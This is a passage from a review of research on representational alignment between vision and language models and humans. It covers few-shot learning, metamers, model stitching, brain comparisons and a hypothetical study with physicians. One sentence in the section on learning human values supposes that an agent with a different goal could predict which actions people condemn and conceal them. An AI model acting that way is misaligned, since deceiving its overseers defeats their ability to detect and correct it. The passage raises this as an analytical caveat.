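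For BREEDS, the evidence that the human data helped is indirect. The teacher improved after training on its own trios, and some students overtook it on one benchmark, which suggests that training did more than copy what the teacher had already learned. Muttenthaler and colleagues infer from this that the human data matter more here. The choice of trios could also explain these gains. BREEDS tests broad categories, and trios with two pictures from one cluster and one from another teach broad categories with or without human data. A network trained from scratch on the trios nearly matched the pretrained models on BREEDS, though its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, against 56% for SigLIP. Random trios led to much lower one-shot accuracy than clustered ones. Mehta and Bonner's networks also became more human-like after training on a few broad classes, without human similarity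 judgements.

Human data can even make a model worse if applied carelessly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned student models directly on the human choices, their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was nearly always lower than the original model's, apparently because they overfitted to the 1,854 objects.

Removing the human data shows how much the rest of the procedure contributes, but it doesn't explain the small remaining gain. That gain might come from matching people, or from fitting the teacher to any large, consistent set of choices. To find out, one could fit the teacher to the same number of choices from a different vision model and adjust the penalty so that the representations move equally far. If the students improved as much, resemblance to people would not be the cause. One could also give students comparable human knowledge in another form, such as names for broad categories,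 and check whether one-shot accuracy rises with agreement with people or with the amount of information supplied.

### Why low alignment might also help

Before AligNet, most evidence on human alignment and generalization came from comparing existing models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that models with either high or low alignment with people would learn best from a few examples.

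Their argument treats teaching as communication. A teacher knows where a new object belongs and describes its position by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cup or to the spoon?" If the student arranges familiar objects as the teacher does, each answer supplies one bit of information. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false in the student's own space, each supplies only

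$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$:

| Fraction of comparisons on which they disagree | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement | 1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 34 | no number is enough | 5.3 | 1 |

The curve is symmetrical because a student that knows most answers are backwards can reverse them.

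Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 image classifiers with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet. These are the average accuracies of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average, and the five least aligned, using the Pearson correlation with human judgements:

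| Test | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Few-shot learning followed the same pattern. Distance from average alignment, in either direction, predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. It predicted less for pictures of clothing and least for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

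The data fit the theory less well than they appear to. In the theorem, learning is slowest when model and teacher disagree on half of all comparisons, as they would if their representations were unrelated. But in the data, the models that learn worst are those with about average alignment, and the average trained image classifier very probably agrees with people on more than half of comparisons. The least aligned models would then be closer to the theorem's worst case than the average ones are, yet they learn better.

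Differences between model families are another possible explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that all the BEiT models they tested had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy. If such models make up much of the low-alignment group, the group's success may be due to how those models were trained. The comparison corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but such a correction cannot remove every difference between families.

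AligNet later tested the high end of the curve by making models more human-like. The largest ImageNet classifier among the students began with the worst agreement on coarse trios and ended with the best. Its accuracy with ten examples per class rose by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest. This would be expected if high alignment helped, though most of the few-shot gain did not depend on human data. Testing the low end would require making a model less human-like without damaging it in other ways.

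*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) provides further evidence that accurate models need not be human-like. It reports that increasing model size, training for longer, and using stronger data augmentation and regularization consistently reduced vision transformers' alignment with human perception of distorted pictures, even though these changes usually improve classification.

### Predicting how people learn

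In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether models generalize as people do. In one task, 91 people assigned photographs to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes in gifts, and learned from feedback after each choice. In the other, 82 people earned points by choosing the right photograph from a pair, which depended on one feature, such as how metallic or how animal-like the object was. No photograph appeared twice, so people could succeed only by generalizing.

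Using each of 86 models' representations, the researchers trained a simple linear learner on the photographs a participant had already seen and had it predict the answer for the next one. They then checked how well these predictions explained the participant's choices. CLIP models did best. Several of them predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the correct answers, so they captured something about how people learn beyond the task's rule.

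Demircan and colleagues then compared models aligned by three methods with their original versions. The methods were gLocal; Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people rely on; and DreamSim, which fine-tunes models on human judgements of visual similarity. None of them consistently improved predictions of people's choices. Harmonization and gLocal improved average accuracy on the tasks, so human alignment can make a model a better learner without making its learning more human-like.

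The result for gLocal is especially informative because its training data and the features that defined the tasks both came from the odd-one-out judgements, which should have given it an advantage. However, all the predictions relied on a linear learner, so a model with the right representations could still predict people's choices poorly if people learn in some other way. The AligNet models came later, and similarity judgements and response times don't show whether they would do better on this test.

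In the same study, vision and language models whose representations had a higher CKA with the features that defined the tasks tended to predict human learning better (correlation 0.67). But the relationship reversed among networks with the same design that were trained on the same pictures. Those trained with CLIP's method, which also uses text, predicted human learning better than those trained on pictures alone, although the picture-only networks had a higher CKA with the task features.

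Being human-like in one respect may not help in another. Models that agreed more with people about which pixels matter tended to be worse at predicting people's choices in the learning tasks (correlation −0.48). Similarly, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that vision models' interpretability to people correlated strongly with alignment on coarse similarity, but not significantly with agreement about which image regions matter. The reported p-values suggest that the second comparison involved only about six models, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

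Whether alignment helps with a task may depend on whether people's judgements emphasise the features that the task needs. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, studied judgements that reflect scene layout, the subject's position and the camera's viewpoint. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* notes that the DreamSim models aligned to these judgements outperformed the originals at counting objects, retrieving particular objects and dividing pictures into regions. Position and layout plausibly matter for all of these tasks. They matter little for deciding whether something is metallic or edible, and DreamSim made predictions of human choices worse in Demircan and colleagues' tasks. The DreamSim models also separated object categories less clearly than the originals did.

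### Learning human values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether human-like representations help an agent learn what people approve of. They used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns from the results. The options were written descriptions of actions, and the reward was people's judgement of the chosen action. They began with morality and extended the experiment to ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They also had people and several language models judge how similar the actions were.

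Similarity matters because the agent must estimate the value of actions it hasn't tried. Suppose it has returned a lost wallet, for a reward of 90, and read a friend's diary, for a reward of 10. To predict the reward for opening a neighbour's letters, it averages these two rewards, weighted by similarity. If it treats the letters as 90% like the diary and 10% like the wallet, it predicts 18 and avoids opening them. If it instead treats them as 20% like the diary and 80% like the wallet, because letters and wallets both carry their owner's name, it predicts 74 and opens them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an agent with unusual representations could do harm while it learns, even if it would eventually learn the right values.

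Wynn and colleagues report that representational alignment supported safer exploration and better generalization. This is some of the most direct evidence that aligning representations can help align values, but the link may be stronger in this setting than elsewhere. People may judge two actions similar partly because they consider both wrong. The similarity judgements would then already contain some of the values the agent is supposed to learn. Comparing these judgements with similarities based only on what happens in each action, such as the objects and people involved, would show how much this matters.

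The reward was also the human judgement itself, so pursuing the reward meant pursuing what people approve of, and the agent didn't have to infer people's values from ambiguous behaviour. An agent with a different goal could use the same human-like representations to predict which actions people would condemn, and then conceal those actions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that human-like representations make values easier to learn, which is weaker than the claim that they make an agent act on those values.

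### Multimodal models and brains

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) extended this training to models that process pictures and produce text, and tried to teach them the reasons behind people's choices. They started from a description of each object on 66 dimensions, such as "metallic", that earlier researchers had derived from the odd-one-out data. For each trio, they removed one dimension at a time and found which removal changed the predicted choice most. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models to produce the explanation followed by the answer.

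The table gives the percentage of 453,642 held-out human choices that each model matched. The noise ceiling was 68.7%.

| Qwen3-VL model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

Much of the apparent gain requires no training. Asking the largest model to reason before answering raised its agreement by 18 points, and fine-tuning added less than one. The model evidently had information about human similarity judgments that it didn't use when it answered immediately. But more information didn't necessarily help. When E and colleagues told the smallest model which dimension mattered most and restricted its reasoning to it, agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%.

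The effects on other abilities were mixed. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, the three models gained between 3.1 and 4.3 points. On MMBench, a broader test of visual understanding, all three lost accuracy, with the largest falling from 87.4% to 83.9%. The fine-tuning data combined 80,000 odd-one-out examples with 228,000 general ones. The comparison models received neither, so either set could have produced the MMMU gains or the MMBench losses. Fine-tuning another copy on the general examples alone would separate the two effects.

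E and colleagues also found that the tuned models' representations matched fMRI recordings from four people better than before. Their maps can show only improvements because they set all negative changes to nearly zero, reasoning that these were tiny and due to computational noise.

The direction of a comparison with the brain matters too. Researchers usually test how well a model's activations predict neurons' responses, but a model could do well on this test and still contain many features with no counterpart in the brain. Predicting the model's units from the neurons exposes such features. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained vision networks with a penalty that controlled how quickly variance fell off from a layer's strongest directions to its weaker ones. They used recordings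 from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex only to evaluate the trained networks.

With a steeper fall-off, the neurons predicted 29% of the variance in the model's units, up from 12%. Prediction in the usual direction, from the model's units to the neurons, got worse. Kostousov and colleagues call this reduction modest, but the harmonic mean of the two scores rose only from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that the usual score fell from roughly 60% to about 33%, though rounding makes the starting value very uncertain.

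The networks' activity also spread over fewer dimensions, which could raise the reverse score by itself. For example, if a network stores two features and the neurons carry only the first, the neurons can predict half of the network's units. Deleting the second feature doubles that share without adding anything to the network that the neurons carry. If the network needed the deleted feature to tell two objects apart, it would get worse at distinguishing them even though its reverse score rose. Kostousov and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so their results don't show whether the networks with higher scores also recognise objects more like monkeys do.

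## What a stronger test would require

An alignment score tests only the first of the five steps from similar geometry to similar behaviour. The other four are that both systems contain the same information, that they use the same parts of it, that they give those parts the same weight, and that all this holds for new items. Several methods can test these claims, though each can mislead in a different way.

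### Stimuli that force a disagreement

The simplest test separates correlated features by hand, as adding the melon and the teaspoon to the cherry and the ladle separates kind from size. This only works if researchers think of the right features. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that relies on a feature few people would think to test. It tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, which differ because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

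Their method needs no such guess. It searches for images that two models confidently classify in different ways. For models A and B and categories $a$ and $b$, the score of an image $x$ is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\ p_B(b\mid x)\,\}$$

If A is 90% sure that an image shows a 7 and B is 80% sure that it shows a 3, the score is 0.8. If B gives the 3 a probability of only 5%, the score is 0.05. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. People then classify the resulting image. They can't agree with both models, so each image is evidence against at least one of them. Ordinary test images are much less informative, because accurate models mostly classify them the same way.

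Golan and colleagues tried this on nine models that recognise handwritten digits. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images often looked meaningless to people. Such images count against both models but reveal little about where people place the boundary between a 3 and a 7. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided the problem by searching only among the outputs of an image generator, which produced object-like forms. Using four image classifiers, they made 1,008 images that two of the classifiers put in different categories, and 60 people chose between the two categories for each image they saw. All four classifiers had been trained to resist small alterations designed to fool them, a kind of training that earlier studies had linked to more human-like vision.

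On images designed to make two models disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices at least 85% of the time. The average over the four models has to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two targeted models matches a given person's choice on every image. The informative result is that no model did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model with human-like category boundaries would have scored at least 85.5%, which would have pushed the others below 50%.

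Seventeen other classifiers that were not used to make the images give a better estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Neither study measured geometry. To test the inference, researchers could take pairs of networks with high and low alignment scores and compare how hard it is to find images on which the two networks in a pair disagree. Finding a few such images would prove little, since a search can probably find some for any two networks that aren't identical. But if they were as easy to find for high-scoring pairs as for low-scoring ones, the score would be a poor guide to behaviour on unusual images.

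### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response in a system, like the cherry and the melon in kitchen system D. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built them for networks that process images or speech. For images, they recorded one layer's response to a natural photograph, then altered an image of random noise until that layer responded in nearly the same way. Every later layer, including the output, then also responds in nearly the same way. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should see the same kind of object in both images.

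People recognised metamers from early layers well. They were close to chance at sorting metamers from late layers into 16 categories, and many of those images looked like noise. The networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well models predict brain responses. Across 26 vision models, scores on that benchmark had no significant relationship with how recognisable the metamers were. Using RSA to compare the hearing models with brains led to similar conclusions.

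Similarity scores miss these differences because researchers usually calculate them on natural inputs, which don't include metamers like these. A model that fails the test has discarded something people use for recognition. Passing is weak evidence, as Feather and colleagues point out, because a system that just copied its input would also pass.

The reverse test needs inputs that people can't tell apart but a model can. Feather and colleagues could not generate these because their method requires access to a system's internal responses. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for them using only people's answers. A computer alters a photograph along a direction taken from a network's layers. The participant briefly sees the original and the altered version, then sees one of them again and says which it was. The computer adjusts the size of the alteration based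 on the answers to find the point where the person stops noticing it. The method finds this boundary only along the directions that the network supplies. It also measures which differences people can see, and many of these may not affect their judgments. For example, a physician can see that two reports have different fonts and still treat them identically.

### Stitching in both directions

Stitching joins the early layers of one trained network, $f$, to the late layers of another, $g$, to test whether the first network's representation contains what the second one's readout needs. Researchers freeze both halves and fit only a simple connecting layer $T$:

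$$h(x)=g_{\text{late}}\big(T(f_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

If $h$ is about as accurate as $g$ alone, the stitch counts as a success.

Stitching that succeeds in one direction can hide a large difference between two systems. Suppose the task is to name the kitchen item. System A names all four correctly, while D registers only the kind and has to guess the size, so it is right half the time. D's readout keeps its usual accuracy when it receives A's representation, because the connecting layer can drop the size. But no connecting layer can restore a size that D never registered, so A's readout falls from 100% to 50% when it receives D's representation. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide each stitched accuracy by the receiving network's usual accuracy and take the lower of the two ratios, here 0.5. On real networks, the two directions often gave clearly different results. Almudévar and Ortega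 also prove that representations which can replace each other perfectly on a detailed task can do so on any coarser version of it. The converse does not hold, so a test should use the most detailed task available.

Success in both directions can still mislead if researchers train the connecting layer on the task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to read grey handwritten digits. They then trained a connecting layer to make the digit reader give the right label for each colour. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, although none of its inputs contained a digit. The digit reader scored 99.0% on real digits. Random noise also worked if it came in ten clusters. This is probably because the digit reader already has ten well-separated regions, one for each answer, so the connecting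 layer only needs to learn which cluster to send to which region.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that connecting layers trained in this way tend to produce representations unlike any the receiving half normally gets. When they compared the layers of a single vision transformer, this kind of stitching identified a layer as most similar to itself only 24% of the time. They recommend direct matching, which uses no labels and fits the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's own representation of each input. In the same comparison, direct matching identified the layer as most similar to itself every time.

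Direct matching doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a network on photographs in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the category, much as its position had in the work of Dujmović and colleagues. In its deep layers, this network still appeared compatible with an ordinary one under every standard way of fitting the connecting layer.

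Their solution combines stitching with metamers. They replace each training image with a metamer for the sending network, and fit the connecting layer to the receiving network's response to that metamer. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiving network responds as it would to the original image, so the result changes little. But when the pixel network's metamer is made from a cat image, it may contain nothing that an ordinary network would recognise as a cat, and then the connecting layer learns nothing useful about cats. In this test, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance. It also fell, though less, between ordinary networks with different random starts, so a low result means little without such a pair for comparison. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from an untrained network as another control, to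 see how much the connecting layer achieves by itself.

### Changing the same feature in both systems

Neither metamers nor stitching can distinguish two systems that both store $(a,\ 0.3b)$ when one acts on $a$ and the other on $b$. A causal test can, because reversing $b$ inside both systems changes the second system's answer on all eight items and leaves all of the first system's answers unchanged.

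In trained networks, researchers can find a feature's direction with Lampinen and colleagues' method, move each network's state along its own direction, and check whether the outputs shift in the same way for each item. Each move must change the feature by the same amount, even if the distances differ. In the example, reversing $b$ takes a move of 0.6 units and reversing $a$ takes a move of 2. Moving 0.6 units in both cases would reverse $b$ but only weaken $a$, so the first system would wrongly seem to ignore $a$.

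A large push can also create a state that never occurs naturally, the same problem that Balogh and Jelasity found with trained connecting layers. Copying the feature's value from the network's response to another real item reduces this risk. An equally large push in a random direction shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. If changing the feature has no effect, the network may not use it, or may store a second copy elsewhere. This is another reason the small effect Usama and Chang found when they removed directions from language models is hard to interpret.

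Nobody can reverse a single feature inside a person's head in this way. Researchers have to change the input instead, such as one detail of a picture or text, and compare how much the person's and the model's answers change. This is still a causal test, but it covers the whole path from input to answer. If the answers change differently, researchers can't tell from this test where along that path the person and the model diverge.

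### Patterns across brain regions

Researchers can record many parts of a person's brain at once, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) uses this to make comparisons of geometry more demanding. It compares 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched over 1,000 short video clips. Very different models matched a given brain region about equally well. With regression as the measure, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region.

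They therefore propose comparing a model layer with all 19 visual regions and checking the whole pattern of scores. The example below uses invented numbers for four regions, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the fusiform face complex (FFC), a much later one.

| Similarity to another person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | FFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
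| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

P and Q match V1 equally well. But P's scores fall off across the regions just as the brain's do (correlation 1.0), while Q matches late regions almost as well as early ones (0.32). Q may be useful for predicting V1, but it probably mixes in features that V1 lacks.

In the real data, each region's pattern was very similar from person to person, and no model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA video models had the best overall similarity scores but poor patterns for most regions. Because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, and P's are only half the brain's, Höfling and colleagues require a model to do well on both the score and the pattern, which left far fewer candidates for most regions. The method still compares only geometry, so a model could pass it and use the information differently from the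 brain. Höfling and colleagues also call for rigorous causal tests.

### A worked design: physicians and trial reports

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model that represents the facts in a medical trial report the way physicians do will also treat the same facts as important. The following design is hypothetical, and so are any numbers without a cited source.

The researchers would take 40 reports of drug trials, all newer than the model's training data, and divide each into 12 facts, such as the size of the main effect, its margin of error, the side effects, the number of patients who dropped out and the funder. Published reports tend to put important results in prominent places, so a model could identify many of them by position alone. To detect this, the researchers would write eight versions of each report, covering every combination of a large or small effect, a wide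 or narrow margin of error, and an early or late result. If a model relies on position, its judgement of a result's importance will change when only the position changes.

**Geometry.** Ten physicians each see one version of every report and drag its 12 facts around a screen so that similar facts lie close together. At two minutes per report, this takes 80 minutes. They judge what the facts are about and ignore importance, which would otherwise be built into the similarity judgements. The researchers calculate distances between the model's activations for the same facts, at a layer they chose beforehand using other reports. RSA then compares the physicians' 66 distances for each report with the model's. The researchers don't fit the model's representations to the physicians' judgements, because fitting could remove the differences in weighting they want to study.

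**Importance.** Ten other physicians choose which facts a colleague would need to decide whether to prescribe the drug. They keep eight facts, then four, then two, then one. A fact's score is the number of cuts it survives, from 0 to 4. The model follows the same instructions, so the test doesn't compare experts' ratings with a model's summaries.

**Noise ceiling.** Following Reznik and colleagues' approach, the researchers predict each physician's scores from the average of the other nine, which gives a lower bound, and from the average of all ten, which gives an upper bound. If any two physicians' scores correlate at $r$, the average of $n$ others should correlate with one physician at

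$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

The three physicians in the summary study by Trienes and colleagues had an agreement of 0.46. At that level of agreement, ten physicians would give a noise ceiling with a lower bound of 0.64 and an upper bound of 0.72. With three physicians, the lower bound would be only 0.54, which a mediocre model could reach more easily.

**A changed goal.** The physicians and the model repeat the task with different reports, this time to decide whether to warn patients who already take the drug. The physicians' average scores might change like this:

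| Fact | Prescribing | Warning patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of main effect | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Margin of error | 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Side effects | 2.0 | 3.8 | +1.8 |
| Dropouts | 1.2 | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| Funder | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A model that reproduced the first column regardless of the new goal would still correlate with the second column at 0.55. A stronger test would therefore compare the changes between the two columns, because such a model would show no change.

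The test should include a type of text unfamiliar to the model, so the researchers rewrite some of the reports as time-stamped logs, which list the facts in the order staff recorded them and have no headings or conclusions. Researchers rarely know everything in a model's training data, so a format invented for the experiment is the safest choice. Physicians work from the logs too, because the format may lower their agreement with each other, and therefore the noise ceiling.

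**Causal edits.** The researchers change one fact in some of the reports, such as raising the dropout rate from 3% to 30%, and ask the model and the physicians how likely they would be to prescribe the drug. The model can read both versions with no memory of the other, but a physician would remember the first, so different physicians have to read each version and the researchers can compare only their group averages. The researchers can also edit the model's activations along the direction that represents the dropout rate.

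Each step of the inference can then fail separately:

| Step | Result that would count against it | What is feasible with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry, so similar information | An edit changes physicians' decisions but barely changes the model's layer | Edited reports |
| Similar information, so similar use | The layer registers the edit, but only the physicians' decisions change | Edited reports, but no internal changes |
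| Similar use, so similar weight | The model's importance scores fall below the noise ceiling | The full selection task |
| Similar weight, so similar treatment of new cases | The model matches physicians at first, but not after the goal or format changes | Both changes |

Physicians can do the parts of the test that require only reading and choosing. Researchers would have to infer the physicians' representational geometry from their judgements or from brain scans, which are coarse. They also can't feed the activations of a model's layer into the rest of a physician's brain, so stitching in both directions is impossible. The design could therefore show that physicians and the model both rely on the dropout rate, but not that they do so at corresponding stages of processing.

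A single model could refute the claim that similar geometry guarantees similar salience. Its geometry would have to match the physicians' as closely as theirs match one another, and its importance scores would have to fall clearly below the lower bound, even after allowing for the choice of physicians and reports. A model whose geometry matched less closely wouldn't test the claim. A model with unusual geometry and physician-like priorities wouldn't count against it, because the claim doesn't imply that similar salience requires similar geometry.

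Testing the weaker claim, that geometry is a useful guide to salience, requires many models. Ideally these would include versions of one model whose geometry researchers had moved towards the physicians', and control versions moved equally far in another direction. To save the physicians' time, the researchers could choose the reports on which the models' priorities differ most. The claim would fail if models with more physician-like geometry matched the physicians' priorities no better than other equally capable models, or if they matched them better only until the goal changed.
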